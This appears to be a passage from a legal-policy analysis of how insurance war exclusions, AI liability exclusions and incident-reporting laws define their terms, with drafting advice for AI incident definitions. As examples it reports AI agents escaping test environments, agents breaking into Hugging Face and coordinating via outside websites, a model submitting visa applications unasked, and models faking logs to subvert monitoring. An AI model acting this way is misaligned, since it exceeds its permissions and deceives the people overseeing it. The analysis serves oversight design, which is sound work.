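Cyber insurers had a harder problem, because it is rarely clear who ordered a cyberattack. In November 2021, while Merck was still in litigation with its insurers, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, published four model exclusions numbered LMA 5564 to 5567. In August 2022, Lloyd's issued market bulletin Y5381, which set minimum requirements for such clauses. From March 2023, every standalone cyber policy sold at Lloyd's had to meet them.

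Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) lists the requirements. A policy must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. It must make clear whether the exclusion covers computers outside the impaired state. It must set out a "robust basis" on which the parties agree how to attribute an attack to a state.

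The Lloyd's Market Association reissued all four of its war and cyber exclusion clauses in January 2023, each in an A version with an attribution rule and a B version without one. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) reported that the most popular was LMA 5567A, the A version of the fourth clause. That version, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, excludes losses from a war, from a cyber operation that is part of a war or of the immediate preparation for one, and from a cyber operation that turns a state into an "impacted state". It does not use the words "hostile" or "warlike", which Merck's insurers had relied on unsuccessfully.

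The 2023 clause defines war as "armed conflict involving physical force", either between states or as part of a civil war, insurrection, "military action" or similar struggle. A cyberattack alone therefore cannot be a war. The 2021 version, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, also included the destruction of property by order of a "public or local authority". Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022) pointed out that Hamas, which the Ninth Circuit had held could not wage war for insurance purposes, might well be a local authority. The 2023 version dropped the "public or local authority" wording but doesn't specify whose "military action" counts. An insurer can read the phrase to cover any organised armed force. A policyholder can answer that the terms listed with it all describe struggles over who governs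 a country, so an exchange of rockets is not enough.

In 2021 a **cyber operation** meant the use of a computer "by or on behalf of a state" against a computer system of or in another state. The 2023 clause requires the state to act itself or to direct or control the use, which makes it harder to exclude attacks by volunteers who merely sympathise with a government. The definition is otherwise broader, because it now includes copying information, and so covers espionage, and no longer requires the target to be in another state.

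Suppose a government pays and shelters a hacking group but lets it choose its own targets. The insurer would say that the group is "under the control" of the state. The policyholder would say that the clause refers to control over the *use of a computer system*, so the state must have controlled this particular attack. The policyholder's reading follows the text more closely. It also makes the exclusion harder for the insurer to prove because, as Simmons & Simmons observe, it may be easier to show that a state backs an organisation than that it backed one attack.

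**Impacted state.** A state is impacted if a cyber operation has a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning because the operation disrupted an "essential service". In *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), the law firm Allens asked whether the impact in one of the 2021 clauses must involve harm to human life or whether disruption to daily life is enough, and when disruption becomes major. Simmons & Simmons ask how long the harm must last, and whether the exclusion still applies if the state quickly restores its security. The clause sets no threshold in people, days or dollars.

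The clause lists financial institutions, health services and utilities as examples of essential services, but the list is not exhaustive. Lockton's *Cyber insurance* notes that whether transport and telecommunications count is therefore open to interpretation. A single hospital group might also fear that any serious attack on it would count as an attack on an essential service. Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a catalogue of wordings the association has assessed, includes versions from AIG and Zurich that address this by not applying where the operation affects only the insured.

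### What the new clauses would have done to Merck

*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), an update from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, sorts the clauses on the market into seven types. Four differ in ways that would have mattered to Merck, whose NotPetya losses were mostly in the United States. The table assumes that the insurers could prove Russia controlled the attack, and that the attack significantly impaired Ukraine but not the United States.

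| Type | What it excludes | Merck's American losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (such as LMA 5564A) | All state-backed cyberattacks | Excluded |
| 2 (such as LMA 5565A) | Attacks that are part of a war, and all losses from attacks that significantly impair a state | Excluded |
| 3 (such as LMA 5567A) | As type 2, but covers losses outside the impaired state if the attack was not part of a war | Covered, unless NotPetya was part of a war |
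| 4 | As type 3, but also covers losses outside the warring states if the attack was part of a war | Covered |

Under Type 3, the parties could dispute whether NotPetya was "part of a war". Fighting was already under way in eastern Ukraine in 2017, so an insurer could cite the White House's statement on NotPetya to argue that it was. Merck could argue that corrupting tax software did nothing to support the troops, and that a shared enemy does not make the cyberattack and the fighting one campaign. If Merck lost that argument, the exception for computers outside the impacted state would not help it, because the exception applies only to attacks outside a war.

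Under type 4, Merck would not have needed to win that argument. Since January 2025, Lloyd's has barred its syndicates, the groups of investors that underwrite policies there, from using type 4 clauses. They can still sell the cover, but only as a clear and separate grant. This is a good rule for drafters generally, because a buyer can see and price a separate grant more easily than an exception within an exclusion.

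The broadest clause would be the simplest to apply once the parties agreed who was responsible. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) would apply if a state copied one small company's customer list, however little harm that did. Insurers avoid disputes over what counts as "major" only by giving customers much less cover.

### When no government has spoken

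An attribution rule matters most in the first months after an attack, when the victim needs money and officials have not blamed anyone. Under the 2021 version of LMA 5567, the "primary but not exclusive" factor was whether the government of the country where the affected computer was located had attributed the attack to another state. Until that government did so, the insurer could rely on an "objectively reasonable" inference about who was responsible, and it did not have to pay "during this period". If the government took unreasonably long, said nothing or announced that it could not tell, the insurer had to prove attribution from other evidence.

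Two of those phrases favoured the insurer. The clause did not define an "unreasonable length of time". The United States took more than six months to blame Russia for NotPetya, which might seem quick to an intelligence agency but not to a company without working computers. "During this period" was also ambiguous. The insurer could argue that it owed nothing for as long as the government was silent, while the policyholder could argue that payment stopped only if the insurer had first drawn a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. On the insurer's reading, it could withhold payment after almost any serious attack simply because no official had commented.

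In the few days before OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face break-in, an insurer might reasonably have inferred from the scale of the attack that a foreign state was responsible, but it would have been wrong.

LMA 5567A dropped the hierarchy and the pause in payment. The policyholder and insurer must now consider "such objectively reasonable evidence that is available to them", which may include a government's formal attribution, and the insurer keeps the burden of proof. Without a government attribution, the insurer must prove its case with other evidence, which favours the policyholder. But the clause does not specify what happens if the two sides disagree about the evidence, and it sets no timetable. An insurer might argue that "reasonable" evidence of a state's involvement is enough, while the policyholder would reply that the insurer must still show the state was probably responsible,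 because the burden of proof has not changed.

The B version of the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023) has no attribution rule. According to the association's catalogue, an insurer that uses such a clause must tell Lloyd's how it expects to handle attribution. The catalogue puts the same note beside wordings from Beazley, Mosaic and others. But the explanation goes to Lloyd's, and nothing in the clause makes it part of the customer's contract.

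Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), a competing wording, has two conflicting rules for cases where the impacted state has not attributed the attack. "In the absence of attribution" by that state, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. If the state "does not" attribute the attack, the insurer must prove attribution. An insurer would cite the first rule and a policyholder the second. The 2021 Lloyd's clause avoided this overlap by allowing the inference only before attribution, although it set no time limit on that period.

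No court appears to have ruled on any of these clauses. Simmons & Simmons called the new wordings "largely untested" in March 2026, and Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained* says insurers have rarely invoked war exclusions in cyber policies. Also in March 2026, hackers aligned with Iran claimed a significant attack on Stryker, an American medical-device company, according to Brown & Brown's *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*. If a victim of such an attack had LMA 5567A in its policy, almost every term would be in dispute. The insurer would have to prove that Iran controlled the hackers, and then show either that the attack was part of the war in the Middle East or that losing one manufacturer had a major impact on how the United States functions.

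Simmons & Simmons add that many policies outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause that predates the Second World War. They also think an English court might well have decided the Merck case differently, so a policyholder cannot assume that an old clause is weak everywhere.

### Exclusions for generative AI

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the part of the data company Verisk that writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced three AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to other people. According to *Insurers Start Excluding AI Risk in Some Policies*, by the insurance broker InterWest, form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury (which includes claims such as defamation). CG 40 48 excludes only personal or advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to cover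 for products and completed work. InterWest says that about 86% of American property and casualty policies contain some ISO language, but insurers choose whether to add these forms. In July 2026 filings to use AI exclusions were rising, but it was too early to know how widely insurers would apply them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

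The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based this definition on existing ones from governments and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. The definition could still cover much more than what most people call generative AI.

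The first difficulty is the word "responses". Suppose a warehouse robot's vision system mistakes a worker for a box and the robot hits him. The insurer could argue that the system was trained on data and that its output was a response to what the camera saw. The policyholder could argue that text, images, audio, video and code are all made for people or computers to read, and that a movement isn't. The phrase "including but not limited to" before the list supports the insurer's reading, but if both readings are reasonable, contra proferentem favors the policyholder.

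The word "ability" leads to a different dispute. If the robot also has a chat function, it has the ability to create content, so the insurer could argue that any injury the robot causes comes from generative AI, even if nobody was using the chat function. The policyholder would reply that the chat function had nothing to do with the accident. A drafter could prevent this dispute by excluding only losses that result from content the system generated.

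The forms exclude injury "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that this may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. If a site manager uses a chatbot to draft a safety plan and approves it without checking that it includes a needed guardrail, the insurer can attribute a resulting fall to the chatbot, while the contractor can blame the manager. Amazon's "user error, not AI" argument would help a company with this exclusion argue for coverage.

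Some insurers have gone further with what the market calls "absolute" exclusions. Agent Liability EU's *AI Policy Exclusions* ranks W. R. Berkley's form PC 51380 among the broadest because it extends to directors' and professional liability insurance, though the guide is anonymous and so weaker evidence than the forms themselves. Dropping the word "generative" from an exclusion removes the argument about "content or responses" but creates another about whether a spam filter or a spreadsheet's forecasting tool is AI. Once most office software has some AI in it, a policyholder could argue that a literal reading would leave almost nothing insured. A court might side with the policyholder, as the Second Circuit sided with Pan Am.

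### Cover for AI failures

Insurers also expressly cover AI losses, but exclusions are more common, according to Fenwick's *The End of Silent AI*. The law firm compares this with "silent cyber", the period when ordinary policies neither included nor excluded cyberattacks. In 2019 a British regulator told insurers to reduce such unintended exposure, and Lloyd's then required every class of business to either exclude or cover cyber losses. Simmons & Simmons says the rush to comply caused confusion and inconsistency in the market.

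The same thing could happen with AI if insurers write the exclusion and the cover in different words. Suppose a company's general policy excludes anything arising out of generative AI, and its separate AI policy pays when a model "malfunctions". If the company's AI customer service agent works as designed and gives someone accurate instructions, which they use to injure a neighbour, the claim may fall outside both policies. The first insurer would say that AI was a cause, and the second that nothing malfunctioned. The word "failure" would have the same problem. A customer would think an AI system had failed if it completed its task in an unwelcome way, but an engineer could say that it did what its instructions allowed.

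A buyer who cannot get matching wording is better off with overlapping policies than with a gap between them. In *Watford Community Housing Trust v Arthur J. Gallagher*, an English case about a cyber loss that Simmons & Simmons describe, three policies each provided that they would pay only after any other applicable policy. The court treated the three provisions as cancelling one another out and let the policyholder choose which insurer to claim from. The insurers could then dispute contributions among themselves.

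Courts have already interpreted the kind of wording that AI endorsements, which are amendments attached to a policy, will depend on. Insurance Business' *Court blocks HSB's ransomware sub-limit in first-of-its-kind cyber ruling* reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that an endorsement's $250,000 ransomware limit did not cap the policy's cyber extortion cover, because the court would not fill gaps in the endorsement on the insurer's behalf. An insurer that attaches a one-page AI exclusion to a long policy runs the same risk unless it states which parts of the cover the exclusion changes.

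### Incident clauses in supply contracts

The AI laws require developers to report incidents to authorities, so a business customer usually depends on its contract to hear about one. These contracts tend to take their definition of an incident from data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach "without undue delay". A breach is a security failure that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. AI vendors that handle customers' data have reason to copy this rule into their published terms, because it already binds them.

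The formula works badly for events that AI systems cause. Anthropic's model submitted the visa applications without being asked, but nobody's data leaked. An AI coding tool can take a service offline for 13 hours without losing any personal data. A vendor could truthfully tell its customers that it had no "security incident" in a year when its agents escaped several times.

An event that looks like a breach may fall outside a policy's definition of one if the customer gave the agent its password. Simpson Thacher's *Deeming Cyber Policy Ambiguous* (2025) describes an insurance policy that defined a security breach as a failure of computer security to prevent "unauthorized access or use". The vendor would argue that the customer authorised the agent's access, and the customer would reply that it never authorised this use. Without the words "or use", the vendor would have the better argument,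 so a customer should insist on that wording.

That policy also covered damages to third parties "for a security breach". The policyholder, NMHC, did not pay money it owed to another company, OptumRx, which sued. NMHC and its insurer, Beazley, agreed that a security breach had occurred but disputed whether OptumRx's claim was "for" one. An appeals court in New Mexico found the phrase ambiguous and ruled for NMHC.

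A contract may provide for notice of an incident but not termination, or the reverse. Many commercial contracts allow a customer to terminate for a "material breach" that the supplier doesn't correct in time. An escape by the vendor's model, however alarming, may not breach any promise in the contract. The vendor can also say that it corrected the problem by patching the test environment. A customer who wants to leave after an incident needs a termination right triggered by the incident itself, and a vendor that grants one will want a narrow definition of "incident". A workable compromise is a broad definition for notice, which adds little burden for the vendor, and a narrower one for termination.

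A contract can borrow a statutory definition to save this effort, but statutes change. Suppose a customer signed a contract in January 2026 that let it terminate after a "safety incident" as defined in New York's RAISE Act. That definition covered a harmless escape until the legislature replaced it with California's narrower one. If a harmless escape then occurred, the customer would argue that the parties chose the definition in force when they signed. The vendor would argue that they meant to follow the statute as amended, and that the old definition no longer existed. Both readings are reasonable unless the contract specifies which version applies.

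The EU's postponement has a similar effect. If a contract signed in early 2026 requires notice of serious incidents involving a "high-risk AI system under the AI Act", the supplier can now argue that the clause has no effect until December 2027. A change in the law can also hurt the supplier. If California widens its definition, a vendor that promised to follow SB 53 "as amended" would have to give customers more notices, and perhaps more termination rights, at the old price.

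Insurance drafters have had the same problem with borrowed terms. The association warns in its catalogue that one insurer's exclusion uses eight terms, including "Cyber Attack" and "Loss", that only the insurer's own policy defines. The exclusion therefore meets Lloyd's requirement for clear definitions only if it accompanies that policy or includes the definitions. Under LMA 5567A, if the clause's definition of "computer system" conflicts with the policy's, the policy's definition applies. The parties to a supply contract can guard against the same problem by copying the statutory words into a schedule, giving their date, and stating that later amendments apply only if both parties agree.

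### The drafting moves and their record in court

| Drafting move | Example | Litigated? |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the act and ignore who did it | Hijacking and sabotage in AVN 48B | Yes. The hijacking wording reached the courts after the Guangzhou collision, and the Second Circuit thought an earlier version might well have worked against Pan Am |
| List specific government acts | "Restraint" and "detention" in AVN 48B | Yes. The wording covered Russia's export ban, but an appeal is pending on other parts of the judgment |
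| Use the same words in the exclusion and the separate cover | Pan Am's policies; the Russian aircraft leases | Yes. Both policyholders won, after long trials over which insurer should pay |
| Require physical force for "war" and exclude cyberattacks separately | LMA 5564 to 5567 | No |
| Set a threshold of harm to a state | "Major detrimental impact" in LMA 5567A | No |
| Rely on a government's attribution, with a fallback if it is silent | LMA 5567 (2021); Munich Re | No |
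| Define a technology by what it is able to do | "Ability to create content or responses" in Verisk's forms | No known ruling; the forms date from January 2026 |
| Change a policy by endorsement without stating which covers it affects | The $250,000 ransomware limit | Yes. The insurer lost |
| Connect the label to the payment with one short word | "For a security breach" | Yes. The court found it ambiguous and the insurer lost |
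| Borrow a definition from a statute | "Safety incident" as defined in the RAISE Act | Not for AI. The Ninth Circuit refused to carry a meaning of "war" over from a pollution law |

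## Choosing between listed events, harm thresholds and general standards

An incident definition can list events, set a threshold for harm or apply a general standard. California's SB 53 lists four events, and a threshold might be $1 billion in damage. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident uses the standard "significant", which requires judgement. A company can escape a list if what happened is not on it, and a threshold by measuring the harm so that it comes out just below. It can escape a standard by arguing that the incident does not meet it, which is worth paying for as long as the label would cost more. Most definitions in force combine the three, and the combination determines what the parties will argue about.

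### One attack or two

The insurance claim for the World Trade Center tested all three approaches against the same facts, because about two dozen insurers had covered the buildings under different wording. Silverstein Properties, a developer, took a 99-year lease on the complex in 2001 and bought $3.54 billion of cover "per occurrence". The attacks of 11 September caused a loss far above that amount. The insurers owed up to about $3.5 billion if the two plane crashes were one occurrence, and up to $7 billion if they were two. Only one insurer, Allianz, had issued a final policy by then. The others had signed binders, temporary contracts that did not define "occurrence", so the courts had to decide for each insurer whose standard form supplied the missing terms.

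Silverstein's broker, Willis, had sent many of the insurers its own form, which treated all losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. In 2003 the Second Circuit held that three insurers had adopted that form. According to the opinion, reproduced on OpenJurist as *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, no reasonable person could deny that two crashes sixteen minutes apart, under one plan, were at least a series of similar causes. The court ruled for the three insurers without a trial, but they provided only $112 million of the coverage, or about 3%, according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003).

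Another insurer, Travelers, had used its own form, which left "occurrence" undefined. Silverstein argued that New York law gave the word one settled meaning, the direct physical cause of a loss, so two planes made two occurrences. The Second Circuit found no settled meaning and left a jury to decide what the parties had intended. It thought the jury could reasonably find either one occurrence or two.

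Two trials followed. In the first, the jury had to decide which insurers had adopted the Willis form. It found for the reinsurer Swiss Re in May 2004, after ten weeks of trial and more than two weeks of deliberation, according to Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Affirms Trial Court in World Trade Center Suit* (2006). The second trial concerned nine insurers that had used their own forms. That December the jury found two occurrences for all nine, which doubled their potential bill from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion, as Bagli (2004) reported in the *New York Times*. The Second Circuit upheld both sets of verdicts in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* (2006).

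| Insurers | Wording | Who decided | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, with $112 million of the cover | Willis form | Judges, without a trial | One |
| Nine companies and 20 Lloyd's syndicates | Willis form, though Silverstein denied that it applied | A jury, on whether it applied | One |
| Nine companies, with $1.1 billion of the cover | Their own forms | A jury, on what the parties intended | Two |

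The Willis definition settled what "occurrence" meant, but the parties then spent ten weeks disputing which contracts included it. An incident law is open to the same kind of dispute over the terms that determine who is subject to it. For example, a developer that cannot deny its model escaped may still be able to argue that the model was not a frontier model.

Some of the nine losing insurers had defined an occurrence as losses arising out of one "event", but had not defined "event". The Second Circuit held that the word could mean the whole coordinated attack or a single crash, so their cases went to the jury along with those of insurers that had not defined "occurrence". The EU AI Act similarly leaves the word "incident" undefined.

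Allianz's policy also listed perils, including hurricanes, riots, and "vandalism and malicious mischief", and counted all losses from a listed peril within 72 hours as one event. Allianz argued that the attacks were vandalism. The trial judge doubted that anyone had ever described Pearl Harbor that way, and the Second Circuit added that Allianz could have named terrorism. A 72-hour rule is easy to apply to a listed peril. Four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, and an insurance economist told Bagli that insurers had treated them as four occurrences because they were more than 72 hours apart.

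The people drafting these forms didn't know which reading of "occurrence" would favor them. Willis wrote a broad definition because it normally helps the policyholder, who then pays one deductible instead of several. It hurt the policyholder only when the loss exceeded the limit. Travelers had earlier insisted on four occurrences and four deductibles after an arsonist set fires at four California courthouses. A federal appeals court adopted that position on 11 September 2001, and Travelers then had to argue that the destruction of the World Trade Center was a single occurrence.

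The courts' rulings capped Silverstein's recovery at $4.68 billion (Claims Journal, 2007). Insurers had already paid about $2.55 billion when the last seven settled for $2 billion in May 2007, so he recovered about 97% of the maximum. In the settlement, he gave up a claim for $500 million in interest (JURIST, *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached*, 2007). The two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the litigation.

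AI incident laws have the same counting problem. SB 53 applies its catastrophic-risk threshold to "a single incident", so a developer close to the threshold would want to count an attack as several incidents. If the state were seeking up to $1 million per violation, the same developer would want the attack counted as one. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted either way. A drafter can easily settle this in advance, for example by treating everything that follows from one test run as one incident for every purpose.

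### A closed list that favours recording

American employers must record a work injury if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid. The revised recordkeeping rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, took effect in January 2002 and defines first aid by a list of treatments. The list is complete and includes draining a blister, using an eye patch and drinking fluids for heat stress, according to the Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *OSHA recordkeeping*. Massage and butterfly bandages count as first aid, but physical therapy and stitches count as medical treatment. An ordinary dose of a non-prescription painkiller is also first aid, but if a doctor recommends the same drug at prescription strength, the employer must record the injury, according to the University of Wisconsin System's *Recordability-First Aid vs. Medical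 Treatment, And Significant Diagnosed Injury or Illness*.

OSHA lists the first aid procedures that employers may leave out of their injury records. Its training course *Federal Agency Injury and Illness Recordkeeping* teaches that any procedure missing from the list is not first aid. SB 53 instead lists the events that developers must report, so an event nobody foresaw falls outside the duty. Both lists are closed and will go out of date. An outdated OSHA list makes employers record too much, which gives them a reason to ask for an amendment. If SB 53's list is outdated, the state does not learn of the missing events, and companies that know about the gap benefit from keeping quiet.

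The list of first-aid treatments has not ended evasion, because an employer can keep an injury off the record by choosing treatments on the list. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, recent guidance to OSHA's inspectors defines first aid as the initial care of an injury and warns that continuing it may be an employer's way of avoiding a record. Suppose a warehouse worker with a strained back gets massages and hot packs from the company nurse for six weeks. Every session is on the list, though the injury plainly needed a doctor. The guidance addresses this by bringing back a general standard, since somebody has to decide when care stops being "initial". It is good evidence that inspectors take the tactic seriously, but it does not show how many injuries go unrecorded.

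This kind of evasion can harm the patient. Drafters of AI definitions should therefore avoid triggers that depend on how the developer responds. For example, a definition that counted only escapes that forced a developer to shut a model down would give the developer a reason to leave the model running.

### Numbers and how firms measure them

Financial firms in the EU have had to report computer failures according to numeric thresholds since January 2025, when the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply. The thresholds are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024).

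| Criterion | Met if |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that matters to the business |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime of a critical service |
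| Geography | Impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Loss or exposure that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

An incident is "major", and reportable, if it affected critical services and either met two of these six criteria or involved a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses. The three EU authorities that supervise banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) made the effect on critical services a mandatory condition and adjusted the client thresholds to reduce the reporting burden, according to a summary of their *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024).

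The regulation closes several ways for a firm to keep an incident just below a reporting threshold. It sets an absolute number of clients as well as a percentage, because with only a 10% threshold, a bank with five million customers could lock out 499,999 of them without reaching it. Firms must measure duration from when the incident occurred, or from the log entry if their logs show that it began before anyone noticed. Downtime includes partial unavailability. Two or more smaller incidents within six months count as one major incident if they have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test, and firms must check for this every month. But a firm that cannot establish the number of clients or the cost may estimate it, and the estimate can be biased in the firm's favour.

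The word "malicious" would cause trouble in an AI case. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a bank. The bank could say, as Hugging Face's chief executive did, that there was no malicious intent, and so avoid the rule that makes one intrusion reportable. If the attack affected a critical service, the bank would probably still have to report it under the harm thresholds, because it lasted longer than 24 hours and reached the news, which would satisfy two criteria.

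NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, has its own thresholds for cloud providers, search engines and other digital services. According to *Implementing Regulation*, a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, they include a death, the theft of trade secrets, and a financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. For any company with a turnover above €10 million, the financial limit is therefore €500,000, far below the $1 billion in SB 53. Under the text in Springlex's *Significant incidents* (2024), it is also enough that an incident "is capable of causing" such a loss. Although the threshold is exact, the company must still forecast whether a blocked intrusion could have caused a loss that large.

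A cloud provider must also report if its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, according to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*. Under a rule like this, a provider gains nothing by disputing the word "outage", as Amazon did in February. A provider that kept some service running could still deny that the service was completely unavailable, so the rule also covers reduced availability for more than 5% of users.

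The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) provides a year of evidence on how DORA's thresholds work. It counted 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per covered firm. More than 60% occurred at banks and other credit institutions, which averaged one every 21 months. Most qualified because of their duration or the number of clients and transactions they affected. Few did much damage. Almost 60% affected no clients or fewer than 1,000, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. In almost 40% of cases the firm reported no cost.

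The ESAs doubt some of these figures. Staff time spent on an incident should count as a cost, so a reported cost of zero may be wrong, and a further 15% of firms left the field blank. One firm applied the criteria differently from everyone else for much of the year, which inflated its sector's total. The ESAs also suspect that banks report too few payment-related incidents. These problems arose among supervised firms that had detailed rules and, in many cases, had been reporting incidents since 2018, so developers new to reporting will probably do worse. The data also can't show how many firms avoided reporting because of how they measured their incidents. For example, a firm that put its losses at €95,000 and met only one other criterion did not have to report, so the ESAs' database would not include it.

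### The arithmetic of "and"

A conjunctive test is one that applies only if every one of several conditions is met. Suppose a definition has three conditions, and for a given event the state has a 70% chance of establishing each. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it establishes all three is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34%. If any one condition were enough, the state would fail only by losing on all three, so its chance would be

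1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.973,

or about 97%. To have a 70% chance under the conjunctive test, it would need about an 89% chance on each condition. With four conditions at 70% the chance falls to 24%, which is one reason why the deception category in SB 53 is so hard to meet.

The conditions in a real definition are rarely independent. Faked logs, for example, are evidence both that a model deceived its developer and that it subverted monitoring. If three conditions each have a 70% chance of being met, and are always met or missed together, the chance of meeting all three is 70%. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely to be met, and in the worst case the chance of meeting all three drops to 10%. A model that deceives its developer very well leaves less evidence of the deception, so a test that requires proof of skilled deception works worst in the most dangerous cases.

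Replacing every "and" with "or" makes some harmless events reportable. Suppose also that a harmless event has a 10% chance of meeting each condition, and that developers have ten serious events and 1,000 harmless ones in a year.

| Conditions required | Serious events caught | Harmless events caught | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | 3 serious, 1 harmless |
| At least two | 78% | 2.8% | 8 serious, 28 harmless |
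| At least one | 97% | 27% | 10 serious, 271 harmless |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for other plausible values. Requiring two of the three conditions, rather than all three, more than doubles the share of serious events caught and adds 27 harmless reports. Drafters who choose between "all" and "any" often overlook this option.

DORA requires an incident to meet at least two of six criteria, but it must also have affected critical services. If each condition again has a 70% chance of being met, an incident will meet at least two of the six criteria 99% of the time, but the critical services condition lowers the overall chance of reporting to 69%. A firm that wanted to avoid reporting would ignore the six criteria and argue that the service was not critical. Any condition that every reportable incident must meet therefore needs the most careful wording in the definition.

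### Near misses and two tiers of report

Reporting near misses mainly gives regulators more time. With a short notice about the German wiki in the spring of 2026, regulators would have known months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI's agents were coordinating through outside websites. The notice might not have prevented anything, but if the definition required harm, regulators would not have known to ask about the coordination.

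DORA lets a firm notify its supervisor of a "significant cyber threat" that has not yet done harm, including one that could have affected critical functions. The threat must also have a high probability of materialising and be able to meet certain of the thresholds for a major incident if it does. A firm that prefers not to notify can therefore argue that the threat fails one of these conditions, or that notice is voluntary anyway. Many companies should still know about their near misses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024), which sets the NIS2 rules for digital services, calls for them to monitor their networks so that they detect and evaluate near misses as well as incidents.

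The usual objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Under DORA, each of the 3,383 incidents required an initial notification, an intermediate report and a final report, which makes more than 10,000 documents in a year, not counting corrections or near misses. By the ESAs' cut-off date in February 2026, final reports were still missing for about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified. But taken together, the reports showed that failures at suppliers and other third parties caused 29% of major incidents, a pattern that no single report could reveal. When many banks use the same supplier, a single failure can also generate dozens of reports, so the rules let the supplier report on behalf of all of them in some cases.

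There are far fewer AI developers than financial firms covered by DORA. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each had 100 such events a year, an authority would receive about ten notices a week, compared with about 65 major incidents a week under DORA. The number could rise quickly as developers run more agents, so a drafter should still keep each notice short.

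A two-tier design would require a brief notice for many events and a full report for a few. A notice could give the date, the model, what it did and whether anyone outside the company was affected. Using the invented figures from the table, suppose that meeting one condition triggers a notice, which takes an hour to write, and meeting two triggers a full report, which takes 100 hours. Developers would write about 281 notices and 36 full reports, taking about 3,900 hours in total. Full reports on all 281 events would take 28,100 hours. About two of the ten serious events would receive only a notice at first, so the authority needs the power to demand a full report on any event reported in a notice.

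DORA, by contrast, requires all three stages of reporting for every reported incident. Under a two-tier rule, most events end with the notice, so a developer has less to lose from filing one, especially if the law provides that a notice admits nothing and keeps it out of public records. Developers may describe serious events blandly to keep them in the lower tier. Even then, the authority would have a dated document, which California lacked in July, to compare with whatever emerged later.

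### A procedure that combines the three

A definition can combine a list of events, harm thresholds and a general clause so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Someone classifying an event would check it against each in that order.

1. **Check a short list of acts.** Examples are an agent reaching a system outside its test environment, a model altering its own logs, and anyone copying model weights without permission. Any one of them requires a brief notice, even if nobody was harmed.
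2. **Check the thresholds.** One death or hospital stay, a fixed sum of loss, or a fixed number of hours before the developer regained control would each require a full report. Events with the same cause within six months count together.
3. **Apply a residual clause.** If the event met neither test, the developer must still send a notice if a competent safety engineer at another company would expect the authority to want to know.
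4. **Check a closed list of exemptions.** It would cover routine events, such as an escape attempt that a test was designed to provoke and that the environment blocked. It could excuse a notice but never a full report.

The list avoids disputes about harm. Under it, the Hugging Face break-in would have been reportable on the first day, without anyone having to find an injury or estimate a loss. But the list misses kinds of failure that nobody foresaw. The harm thresholds catch some of these, once they cause casualties or costs that people can count. Only the residual clause can cover an unforeseen event that has not yet caused harm.

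The residual clause is also the easiest part to dispute. It refers to an engineer at another company because law students in an experiment by Farnsworth and colleagues were less biased when they judged how other people would read a text. The clause should require only a notice, since a court is unlikely to impose a heavy fine for misjudging a general phrase, and a company will spend less to avoid a one-page form. The drafter should also state that the listed acts do not limit the clause. Otherwise a judge may narrow it to similar events, as the New Jersey court narrowed "hostile" because it stood beside "warlike".

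Exemptions need the most restraint, because a notice is required only if none of them applies. Suppose a serious event has a 97% chance of requiring a notice, and the developer has a 10% chance of qualifying for an exemption. The overall chance falls to about 87%. Three such exemptions, each with an independent 10% chance of applying, would reduce it to about 71%.

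## Wording the link between the AI system and the harm

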